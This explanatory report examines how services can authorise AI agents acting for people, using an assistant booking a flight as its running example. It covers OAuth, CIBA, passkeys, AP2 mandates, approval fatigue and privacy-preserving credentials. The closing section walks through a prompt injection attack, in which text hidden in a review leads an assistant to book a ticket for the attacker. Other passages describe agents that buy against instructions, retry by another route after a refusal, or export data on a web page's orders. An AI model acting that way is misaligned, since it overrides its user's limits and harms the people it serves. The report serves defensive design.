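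Supabase has since launched a hosted version of the developer server with an OAuth login. Read-only mode runs queries as a PostgreSQL user that can't write, but it is still optional. The web address that Supabase generates in its dashboard includes the read-only setting, but a developer who types in the basic address gets a server that can write. In September 2025 the company promised tokens with finer permissions. Supabase instructs developers who set up an OAuth application by hand to grant write access to every available scope until the server supports finer ones.

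## How can a service tell whether the person knows what the agent is doing?

A service can get evidence that a person connected an agent, set limits for a task or approved one exact action, but it can't verify that the person understood what they approved. An ordinary access token shows only that someone once connected the agent.

Suppose the airline receives a request to book Dana a $380 flight. There are four levels of involvement she might have had:

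| What Dana did | Evidence the airline can obtain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Connected the assistant | An access token based on her consent | Whether she wants a flight at all |
| Set limits for this task | A signed record of the limits, such as a $400 ceiling | Whether she wants this flight |
| Approved this exact booking | An approval tied to the flight, price and payee | Whether she read the details |
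| Understood what she approved | Only indirect signs, such as the text on her screen | What she thought it meant |

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) shows why a connection alone is weak evidence that the person knows what the agent is doing. A person tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The person may have approved the agent's access weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid token and accepts the order. Only the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy.

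Signatures can close much of this gap, but they can't prove that the person understood what they approved. If Dana's phone requires a fingerprint before it signs, the signature is good evidence that she was there. But she may have tapped without reading, or not realised that the fare excludes a suitcase. The airline could make her type the price before she approves, which would show that she noticed it, but she could still misunderstand the cancellation terms.

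### Consent pages and requests for more permission

On an OAuth consent page, the airline's authorization server describes the permissions, and the assistant supplies its own name and chooses which permissions to request. The assistant can't alter the page if Dana opens it in a browser that only she controls. If the assistant controls her browser too, it may be able to change what she sees or click "Allow" itself, so the click is much weaker evidence that she knows what the assistant is doing.

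The assistant can start with only the permission to search and request others as it needs them. If the MCP server rejects a booking because the token lacks `bookings:create`, the assistant can send Dana back to the consent page to approve that permission too. This is called a step-up request.

Dana now gives her consent close to the time of the booking, so she probably knows why the assistant is asking. But the new token may also cover a second booking an hour later.

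A related OAuth standard lets the airline require a recent login. The MCP server refuses the token and asks for a login no more than, say, 300 seconds old. Dana logs in again, and the new token records the time. This is evidence that she was present a few minutes ago, but she may have thought she was only logging in to look at fares.

### Naming the flight and the price

A scope such as `bookings:create` has no room for a price. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard, let the assistant describe what it wants to do in a structured form:

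```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "flight": "EA218",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "380.00"},
    "payee": "Example Airline"
  }]
}
```

The airline defines the `flight_booking` type and its fields. The assistant can send the request directly to the authorization server, so nothing in the browser can change it. The authorization server then shows Dana a sentence such as "Book flight EA218 on 11 December for $380, payable to Example Airline?" If she agrees, it attaches these details to the token, and the MCP server compares them with the booking it receives. If the MCP server skips the comparison, the details don't restrict anything.

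Here the airline writes the sentence but the assistant supplies the values in it, so if the assistant has picked the wrong day, the page will show that day and Dana has to notice the mistake.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes that the authorization server also sign a record of the text it displayed, the user's response and the time. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns "cheap" into a limit of $50, and the server asks the user to approve adding items under $50 to the cart until 23:59. The record could later help settle whether the user was vague or the agent misread the request.

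However, the rule the service enforces in this example doesn't match the displayed text. The user agreed only to add items to a cart, but the rule checks only that the amount is at most $50, so it would also allow a purchase. The draft is also inconsistent about "night", which it elsewhere defines as midnight to six in the morning. A signed record of the displayed text is useful evidence, but someone still has to make sure that the software enforces the same thing.

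### Approval on a second device

Dana may be away from the assistant when it finds a flight. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets the assistant request her approval on another device:

1. The assistant tells the authorization server which customer it needs to reach and what permission it wants.
2. The server gives the assistant a reference number and sends a notification to the airline's app on Dana's phone.
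3. Dana reads the request in the app and approves it, for example with her fingerprint.
4. The assistant checks back every few seconds with the reference number, and receives a token once she has approved.

The airline's app displays the request, so an assistant running on another machine can't change the screen. But CIBA lets the assistant include a short message to help Dana match the prompt to what she is doing. If the app shows only that message, a hijacked assistant could write "Confirm your $40 seat" while requesting a $400 booking. The airline can avoid this by combining CIBA with a rich authorization request and writing the text itself from the amount and payee in that request.

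CIBA also makes it easy for an attacker who can start requests to pester Dana with prompts, and she might approve one just to stop them. The standard lets the server require a code that only Dana knows before prompting her, but then she has to give the code to the assistant.

### Signing the transaction with a passkey

A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer stores for one website and unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Websites mostly use passkeys for logging in, but the airline could also use one to approve a booking. The airline would compute a hash of the flight, price, payee and a random number, and Dana's phone would sign it after checking her fingerprint. If the assistant then changed the price, the new hash wouldn't match the one the phone signed.

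*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes a general form of this. Its hash also covers details such as the account the money comes from, the fees and the period when the approval is valid. Other companies sell approval devices. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents.

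A normal passkey prompt shows the website's name but not the flight or the price, so Dana has to rely on the web page for those. Software that controls her browser could show her $380 while her phone signs a hash for $980. With Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard for payments, the browser shows the payee and amount in its own window and includes them in the data that the passkey signs. The web page can't alter that window, but software that has taken over the browser or the computer might be able to.

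The problem is older than AI agents. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two finance employees who approve a payment whose on-screen details don't match the file sent to the bank.

### When an employer gives the approval

At work, Dana may never see a request, because Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets her employer approve access for her. This is reasonable when the employer pays for the trip, because the employer is then the principal and can decide what the assistant may do, including setting limits such as economy fares under $400. But the airline should not treat the token as Dana's own consent, and an investigator who finds her name in the log shouldn't assume she knew about the booking. If the assistant tries to cancel her flight home, the airline could still send a CIBA request to her phone.

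### Mandates for a purchase that Dana watches

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person authorised an agent to buy or do, and within what limits. Many descriptions of AP2 are out of date because they cover the "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates of version 0.1. The current version, 0.2, uses open and closed mandates instead, according to FARIGATE, which develops software that checks mandates. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

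AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The assistant therefore can't ask for Dana's approval in its own chat window. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "Trusted Surface", which no language model may run, to show her the terms and get her consent. The Trusted Surface could be a phone wallet, a bank's app, a browser or a non-AI screen within the travel company's app.

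If Dana is present for the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The airline sends the assistant a signed checkout with the flight and the price.
2. The assistant drafts two closed mandates. The checkout mandate is for the airline, and the payment mandate is for the companies that handle the card payment. Both contain a hash of the airline's checkout.
3. The Trusted Surface shows the terms to Dana, checks her fingerprint and signs both mandates.
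4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other company that holds Dana's card details. The provider checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the payment token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which checks that the flight and price haven't changed and takes the payment.
6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

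The signature in the third step can come from Dana or from the travel company. If she has a digital credential from her bank, her wallet can sign with her own key. Otherwise, the travel company can sign for her after getting her consent on its own screen. The airline then has to decide whether to trust the travel company's word that Dana agreed.

A badly designed wallet could also show Dana the wrong terms. In AP2's sample request to a wallet, the agent prepares the mandates and, separately, the text for the confirmation screen. AP2 makes the Trusted Surface responsible for displaying the mandates themselves. A wallet that displayed only the agent's text could show Dana one price and sign a mandate for another.

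AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job as a mandate when the person is present. Mandates are more useful when Dana is away.

### A mandate for Dana's flight

Suppose Dana tells the assistant at 10:00 UTC on 5 December to book one of two direct flights for at most $400, and gives it until 18:00. The Trusted Surface shows her these limits, and after she approves them it signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate would look roughly like this:

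```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{"id": "airline", "name": "Example Airline"}]
    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "flight",
        "acceptable_items": [
          {"id": "EA212-1211", "title": "Direct, 11 Dec, 09:10"},
          {"id": "EA218-1211", "title": "Direct, 11 Dec, 17:45"}
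        ],
        "quantity": 1
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796493600
}
```

The `cnf` entry ties the mandate to the assistant's key, much as DPoP does for a token. The payment mandate contains the price limit:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
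      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 40000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{"id": "airline", "name": "Example Airline"}]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "..."
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796493600
}
```

The last constraint contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can use Dana's payment mandate for an unrelated purchase. The maximum is in cents, so 40000 means $400. However, one example in AP2's documentation sets the same field to 100.50, which looks like dollars. A credential provider that expected dollars would read Dana's limit as $40,000.

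When the assistant finds a suitable fare, it gets a signed checkout from the airline, writes closed mandates for that exact booking and signs them with its own key. It sends them along with the open mandates that Dana approved. The airline checks the flight, and the credential provider checks the price:

| Attempted purchase | Result |
|---|---|
| EA218 for $380 at 14:00 | Accepted |
| EA218 for $410 at 14:00 | Refused by the credential provider, because the price is above $400 |
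| A flight with one stop for $290 | Refused by the airline, because Dana's list doesn't include it |
| EA212 for $380 at 19:00 | Refused, because the mandates expired at 18:00 |
| A second EA218 ticket for $380 at 14:05 | Possibly accepted |

### Replayed and repeated mandates

AP2 protects mandates well against theft. Someone who copies Dana's open mandates can't use them without the assistant's private key. A closed mandate works only for the checkout whose hash it contains, so a thief can't use it for another purchase. The airline also can't raise the price without a new closed mandate.

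The second ticket is harder to prevent, because the assistant has the right key and each purchase is within the limits. AP2 forbids the assistant to use an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. It tells developers to keep those receipts where the language model can't tamper with them. But this relies on the travel company's software to enforce the rule on the company's own agent. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse a repeated mandate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

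A credential provider that keeps a record of the open mandates it has accepted would catch the second ticket. But Dana's mandate doesn't specify a card, so the assistant could take the mandate to another provider that has no record of the first purchase. Dana could prevent this by limiting the mandate to one card.

For repeated purchases, such as a monthly train ticket, AP2 has a budget constraint that limits the total, though some system still has to track the spending.

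### Vague instructions

A mandate also can't be more precise than the instruction behind it. "Book me a cheap flight on Friday" doesn't specify a price, an airport or whether a six-hour stopover is acceptable. In AP2, the agent has to repeat back what it intends to buy, and the person approves that version. This lets Dana correct the assistant, but she may not notice a condition it left out.

AP2's standard constraints identify products by item number. This works for "these shoes in red or blue", but it is awkward for flights if Dana wants any direct flight that arrives before noon, including one the airline hasn't yet put on sale. A developer can define a new type of constraint for this. However, a service must reject a mandate that contains a constraint it doesn't recognise, so the new type is useful only with airlines that have adopted it. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a fallback in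 which the merchant returns an error and the person comes back to approve the final purchase directly.

A precise mandate, like a valid delegation chain, still lets an agent make poor choices, such as buying a $399 ticket when a $310 one is available. AP2 is designed only to limit the damage from such choices. The current version also doesn't cover an agent passing a mandate to another agent, so the search agent can look for flights, but the assistant has to make the purchase itself.

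Mandates would prevent the unwanted shirt purchase only if the retailer required them. It would then refuse the order because the agent had no mandate to buy the shirt. If the retailer also accepts orders with just an ordinary token and a saved card, the agent can buy the shirt without a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, doesn't require them. Its version of 25 August 2026 turns mandates on only if both the business and the agent's platform support them.

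### How other payment protocols differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched on 14 October 2025, mainly identifies which agent is calling. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it uses signed web requests and Web Bot Auth, whereas AP2 is also meant to record what the person authorised and on what conditions. Like any Web Bot Auth signature, the agent's signature wouldn't prove that Dana had set a $400 limit.

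OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, announced on 29 September 2025, connects a chat application to a merchant's checkout. The buyer confirms the purchase in the chat application, which then gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount. The merchant has to trust the chat application about what the buyer saw and agreed to, much as it trusts the travel company when that company signs an AP2 mandate for Dana.

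These protocols can work together, since an airline may want to know both which agent is calling and what its user approved. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is trying to develop common standards. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it had formed a working group on authentication for agents. It is also developing payment specifications that draw on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user authorised. FIDO Alliance says that members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, so the card networks will have considerable influence over the result. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents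 requires open global standards* (2026) that the main work was still ahead.

EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a separate draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

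### Does asking more often make people safer?

The simplest way to keep Dana informed is to ask her before every action. She can stop a mistake before the agent spends any money, and the airline gets an approval for the exact booking. Limits set in advance are less flexible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they may not fit a later situation. Dana's $400 limit might have made sense on Monday, but not after a friend offered her a lift on Wednesday.

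People stop reading permission requests. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

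Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue explains why the share of dangerous commands people caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed about 83% when they had seen few prompts. They may not have understood the commands or expected any danger. Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most of the prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in the outcome. Commands are also harder to read than "$380 to Lisbon", and people may pay more attention when their own money is at stake. The percentages therefore probably don't apply to flight bookings, although the decline over a session may well apply.

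*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems in 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Incident reports can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented, so they don't prove that asking for approval is useless.

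Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. If Dana turns down a $450 return flight, the assistant might buy two one-way tickets for $225 each. To prevent this, the assistant's software would have to treat her refusal as a limit on the whole trip.

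The alternative is to set limits beforehand and send receipts afterwards. An enforced $400 limit works while Dana is asleep, and she can learn about the booking from a receipt while she may still be able to cancel it. AP2 recommends notifying users even when an agent acts without them. But a receipt doesn't help much if she can't cancel the ticket, and she may ignore receipts just as she ignores prompts. Anthropic's figures show that frequent prompts worked badly for commands, but they don't show that limits and receipts work well for purchases.

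Some evidence suggests that people take decisions more seriously when there are fewer, larger ones to make. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Some of them probably just wanted a different plan, but they were at least reading the plans. Showing how an action fits with earlier ones may also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of this in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four approval screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the actions' combined consequences.

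For Dana's flight, a spending limit and a prompt receipt seem enough as long as the fare is refundable and the airline is one she chose. A non-refundable ticket, an unfamiliar payee or a price above her limit is worth interrupting her for. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar design, in which the agent acts alone within its limits but a person must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee, a higher amount or an irreversible payment.

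## How much should a service learn about the person behind an agent?

A service should learn what it needs to carry out the request and deal with abuse, which often doesn't include the person's name. But the records that make an agent accountable can also let services link one person's activities.

Suppose Dana is flying to a job interview that she is keeping from her employer. If she looks for fares herself, the airlines learn that someone visited their websites. Flanagan contrasts this with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to an interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal what a person is trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions they will delegate. No company in the transaction needs all of this information, but mandates and delegation records give parts of it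 to several companies, and Flanagan worries about who might piece it together.

Even one part can matter, because an airline that could read Dana's price limit would know that she would pay $400 for a seat it was about to sell her for $380. With the trace number that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, an auditor could match the companies' records after a bad booking, but the companies could also match them for advertising.

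The techniques below hide Dana from services but not from the travel company, which receives her whole instruction.

### Four things a service might need

Requests to "identify the user" can mean four different things:

| What the service needs | Example | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a person exists | Limiting how many searches each person's agent can make | Any way to recognise the person later |
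| Proof of authority | Letting an agent read a shared file | The name of the agent's principal |
| A stable pseudonym | Recognising a returning customer | A legal name |
| A legal name | Opening a bank account | The agent's wider task and the person's accounts elsewhere |

For the shared file, the service can check a signed token that permits its holder to read that file until 18:00. As Flanagan points out, a service can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. But if someone leaks the file, the owner can't tell which reader did it unless each reader had a different token.

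A bank needs an applicant's name because the law requires it to know its customers. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, has launched tools for banks that also cover AI agents. These tools may help a bank reject fake applicants, but the bank still has to find out which human is applying.

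### Limiting requests without names

An airline may want to limit each customer's agent to 100 searches an hour. It could do this with accounts, but then it would have a record of every search Dana made. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes an alternative based on Privacy Pass, an IETF standard for anonymous tokens:

1. Dana logs in to the travel company, which confirms that she hasn't used up her 100 tokens for the hour.
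2. The assistant generates a random number, disguises ("blinds") it and sends it to a token issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number. The assistant removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The assistant sends the number and signature to the airline with a search. The airline checks the signature and that it hasn't seen the number before.

The issuer never sees the original number, so it can't recognise the token later, even if the airline shows it to the issuer. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 searches. The airline can't cancel the rest of an abuser's tokens, which remain valid until the issuer's key expires. Newer schemes reduce traffic by letting an agent derive many tokens from one credential.

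The limit depends on the travel company preventing duplicate accounts, because someone who opens ten gets ten allowances. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries are due to offer by December 2026. Dana's wallet would prove to one issuer that she holds a government identity credential, and the issuer would sign a fixed number of blind tokens for her. A website would learn only that an issuer it trusts had vouched for a visitor.

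The limit wouldn't hold today, because wallets let a person create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect tokens under each. People can also rent out their tokens. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that used live tests to verify humans, where 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. And if Dana gives her tokens to an assistant, they prove that a person vouches for the software, but the website can't distinguish the assistant's visits from hers or tell whether she knows what it is doing.

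Anonymous tokens can also exclude people. In June 2026, Cloudflare and several browser makers announced an anonymous token system, which Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) presents as a way to stop bots without penalising people who use private browsers. A critical essay, also called *PACT* (2026), argues that Tor users, archives and alternative browsers may have no relationship with an approved issuer. The essay also predicts that people will farm tokens, which would push issuers towards checking users' hardware.

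### A different identifier for each service

A returning customer needs an identifier that stays the same from one visit to the next, but it doesn't have to be the same at every service. A pairwise identifier is one that a login provider creates for a single pair of user and service. OpenID Connect supports these. The provider could keep a secret key K and compute:

ID for the airline = HMAC(K, "Dana, airline")

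ID for the hotel = HMAC(K, "Dana, hotel")

The airline gets the same value every time Dana returns, so it can keep her preferences or ban her. If the airline and the hotel compare customer lists, their values for her don't match. The login provider can still link the two values because it has K.

This protection is easy to undo. Dana may give both companies the same email address or card number, or her assistant may sign its requests to both with a key that only it uses. The assistant could instead use a different key for each service, or the travel company could sign for all its customers with one key, which would identify only the company.

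Designers of anonymous credentials face the same problem. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that each credential produce a code that depends on the website and the current period. A site could then spot a credential used twice, but two sites couldn't compare codes. The paper notes that MoLE, the protocol it builds on, appears to leave the website out of the calculation. Porcelli explains that, as a result, either several sites can recognise the same client or the client can use its credential at only one site per period.

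### Showing part of a credential

Suppose Dana's assistant hires a car and the company needs proof that she has a driving licence. A scan of the licence would also reveal her address and date of birth. With selective disclosure, she can reveal some fields of a signed credential and hide the rest.

In the common format, SD-JWT, the licensing authority combines each field with a random value, called a salt, and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes. Dana's wallet sends the car company the signed list, along with her licence category and its salt but no other fields. The company hashes the category and salt together and checks that the result is in the list. Without salts, the company could find Dana's birth date by hashing every possible date, since a century contains only about 36,500.

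*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an auditor needs proof that an agent exists and of who owns it, but not details of its design or performance.

Selective disclosure doesn't prevent tracking by itself. If Dana shows the same signed credential to two companies, they can recognise it by its signature even when she reveals nothing else. To prevent this, the authority can issue a batch of copies for her to use once each, but Porcelli notes that the authority could still identify her if it worked with one of the companies.

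### Proving that a request meets a policy

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the usual example of a person who proves they are over 18 without revealing their birth date. Selective disclosure can do this only if the issuer included a separate "over 18" field in the credential.

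Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype that uses such proofs for agents' requests. Suppose Dana's employer sets a fare limit for each pay grade, and she doesn't want the booking gateway to learn her grade. The process would be:

1. Developers turn the policy into a set of equations. A one-off set-up produces a key for creating proofs, which the assistant gets, and a key for checking them, which the gateway gets.
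2. The assistant writes its plan, such as "book EA218 for $380", and hashes it.
3. The assistant generates a proof of three facts: it knows the secret behind its public identifier, it has a plan that matches the hash, and the plan and Dana's private details satisfy the policy.
4. It sends the gateway the proof, its identifier, the hash, a one-time number and the time.
5. The gateway checks the proof and makes sure that the one-time number is new and the time is recent. It then permits or refuses the request.

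In 20 runs on a desktop computer, the assistant's side took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the values and 352 to generate the proof. Verifying the 805-byte proof took an average of 309 milliseconds. Each timing includes starting the program from the command line, so a server that kept the program running would probably be faster. A total delay of about 0.7 seconds is acceptable once per trip, but not for every one of hundreds of tool calls.

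The prototype would hide Dana's pay grade but not her activity. The assistant's public identifier is the same each time, so gateways could link its requests. The design also hashes the plan without a salt, so a gateway operator who knew the format could probably identify the flight by hashing every flight on sale until one matched. The airline has to see the flight anyway to book it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the assistant carries out the plan it committed to. The technique is most useful when the reason someone qualifies is more sensitive than the request.

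### Should every agent have a traceable owner?

Some researchers want every agent tied to an identifiable party. An agent has no legal standing, so Otsuka and colleagues want a record that traces its authority back to a person or organisation that has legal standing. Blackburn and colleagues cite similar work proposing that each instance of an AI system carry an identifier linked to an accountable party. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a strict version in which the owner passes a biometric check before the agent gets a credential for a task. The credential contains the owner's ID, the agent's ID and a definition of the task. This would make disputes easier to investigate, but it would also put Dana's identity and her purpose in the same record, a combination that worries Flanagan.

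Others would identify people only when an action has serious consequences. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites give anonymous personal agents free, rate-limited access, as they do anonymous human visitors, and block only agents that behave maliciously. Cloudflare supports signatures that identify an agent's platform but thinks extending them to individual users would create an unacceptable privacy risk. Rescorla and Barnes add that sites could use each bot's identity to discriminate against particular bots.

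Suppose someone who can't be traced sends thousands of agents to reserve seats on an airline's flights without paying, so that real customers find the flights full. An airline that requires a traceable owner would refuse these agents at the start. But if the owner had stolen other people's identities, the records would lead to the victims, and if the owner lived in a country whose courts won't cooperate, the airline may be able to identify them but not take legal action. The rule would also turn away honest people who have no suitable identity document.

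An airline that accepts anonymous agents would instead limit the damage, for example by allowing one reservation per token and releasing unpaid seats after ten minutes, but it couldn't ban an agent's owner. Rescorla and Barnes concede that their system doesn't support lists of banned bots and makes some kinds of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords in bulk, harder to detect. If one issuer's customers cause most of the trouble, the airline can reject that issuer's tokens, but this also shuts out the issuer's honest customers.

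For flight searches, limiting the number of requests seems better than asking for names, because each search costs the airline little. To sell a ticket, the airline needs the passenger's name anyway. Seat reservations fall in between, and a pairwise pseudonym, which identifies a person to only one service, would suit them best if each person could get only one per airline. The airline could then ban someone without learning who they were.

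### Identity held in escrow

Another compromise is to put Dana's name in escrow, where a third party keeps it and reveals it only in a dispute. Her bank could verify her identity and give the assistant a credential containing a pseudonym and the bank's assurance that it knows who she is. The airline could later send the bank evidence of fraud, and the bank would release her name if the case met conditions agreed in advance.

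The airline has to trust the bank to check identities properly and to answer its requests years later. Dana has to trust the bank to protect her name from thieves and to refuse any request that doesn't meet the conditions, even one from a government. If the bank issues a separate credential for each service, it also learns which services she sends her agents to.

A different design encrypts her name inside the credential, so the bank learns nothing about her visits until there is a dispute. Each service would need a freshly encrypted copy, because otherwise services could recognise her by the encrypted text. The designers could also split the decryption key among three organisations and require two to agree, so no single organisation could reveal her name.

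Porcelli's tokens are designed to rule out escrow. The issuer records only a pseudonym and how often its holder collected tokens, and can't see where anyone spends them. The website's records show only that someone spent one. A court could order both to hand over their records and still be unable to match a token even to a pseudonym, except perhaps by comparing times. Porcelli also mentions experimental tokens that automatically reveal their owner after too many uses in one place. These need no trusted third party and might deter someone from reserving hundreds of seats. But they couldn't settle whether Dana had authorised a $650 fare, because that requires someone to weigh the evidence.

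Escrow could also concentrate a lot of sensitive information in a few companies. Porcelli cites a study that found that, in US states that require age checks, one provider served over 60% of the websites that verified ages. The provider often required face photos, government identity documents and the name of the site the person wanted to visit.

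## What can go wrong when every credential is valid?

A valid credential shows that an agent has authority, but not that it is using that authority as its principal wanted. Someone may have manipulated the agent, the agent may have made a mistake, or the principal's instruction may have been too vague. In all three cases, the service can receive a correctly signed request that is within the token's scope.

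### How text can redirect an agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material that an AI model will read, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. The attack works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and can't reliably keep them apart. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that developers of ordinary software fix its steps in code, separately from untrusted data, while an agent works out its steps from text that mixes instructions with untrusted data.

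In Dana's booking, an attack could go like this:

1. The search agent finds some flights and reads a travel website to see which airline is more punctual. An attacker has hidden text addressed to AI agents in a review on that site.
2. The search agent includes the text in the results it sends to the assistant.
3. The assistant treats the text as part of its task and requests a $390 ticket in the attacker's name.
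4. The airline's MCP server checks the assistant's token. The issuer, audience and expiry are correct, and the scope covers bookings. If the token is tied to a key, that check passes too, because the real assistant signed the request.

The search agent has no permission to book, but the assistant does, so the search agent's lack of permission doesn't protect Dana. Like the calendar server that acted as a confused deputy, the assistant uses its legitimate authority for the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, and the airline never receives the hidden text.

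The airline's log won't show the cause either. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions on a web page and uses an employee's token to export a customer list. An `act` entry in the token would show that an agent was involved, but not what the agent had read.

Agents need outside text to do their work, so they can't ignore it. Zhou and Zhang suggest that it may inform a choice within the user's grant but must not extend the grant. A web page could tell the assistant which airport is closer to Dana's hotel, but it couldn't authorise a second passenger. A service that knows the limits of the grant can enforce them, but it can't easily tell whether a dishonest page influenced a choice within those limits.

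### Manipulation, mistakes and vague instructions

The assistant could also send a wrong request with no attacker involved. It might book 12 December when Dana asked for the 11th, or assume after a timeout that a purchase failed and buy a second ticket.

Dana's instruction may also be vague. If she asks for "a cheap flight on Friday", the assistant can book one with a stopover without clearly disobeying her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* contrasts such instructions with button clicks and form entries, which give a clear record of what the user wanted.

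The airline often can't tell these cases apart, because a $390 ticket with a stopover could result from any of them. But different checks help with different causes:

| Check | Manipulation | Agent's mistake | Vague instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's signature, audience and scope | Blocks actions outside the scope | Blocks actions outside the scope | Doesn't settle what the person meant |
| Price limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the cost of a bad guess |
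| Rule that the passenger must be the account holder | Blocks a ticket for the attacker | Blocks a ticket for the wrong person | Little help |
| Detection of repeated requests | Blocks some repeat purchases | Blocks an accidental retry | Little help |
| Approval of the exact booking | Works if the person notices | Works if the person notices | Lets the person decide |

Vague instructions also seem to make manipulation easier. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested attacks on an undefended agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for banking tasks. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 13.9% when the user specified the task fully, and 23.2% for tasks in between. The groups were small, but the same pattern mostly held in other areas. A likely reason is that an injected instruction is harder to recognise as foreign when the user hasn't said what the agent should do.

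### Should a service judge the caller or the action?

Some critics conclude that the industry is verifying the wrong thing. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) argues that sites will be able to use the web's new identity layer to identify an agent, but not to decide whether to let it in. Corbado reports a related comparison between the threats to conventional programs and to agents. The main danger with a conventional program is that someone steals its credential, which the owner can then replace. With an agent, the main danger is that someone influences what it reads, and replacing the credential doesn't help.

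On this view, the airline should look at what the agent is trying to do. It can answer a fare search from almost anyone, but it should be suspicious of a request to refund a ticket to a new bank account, even from a well-known agent. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* similarly argues that a valid token isn't enough to decide whether a particular call should run. Its publisher, Permit.io, sells software that makes such decisions, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's product.

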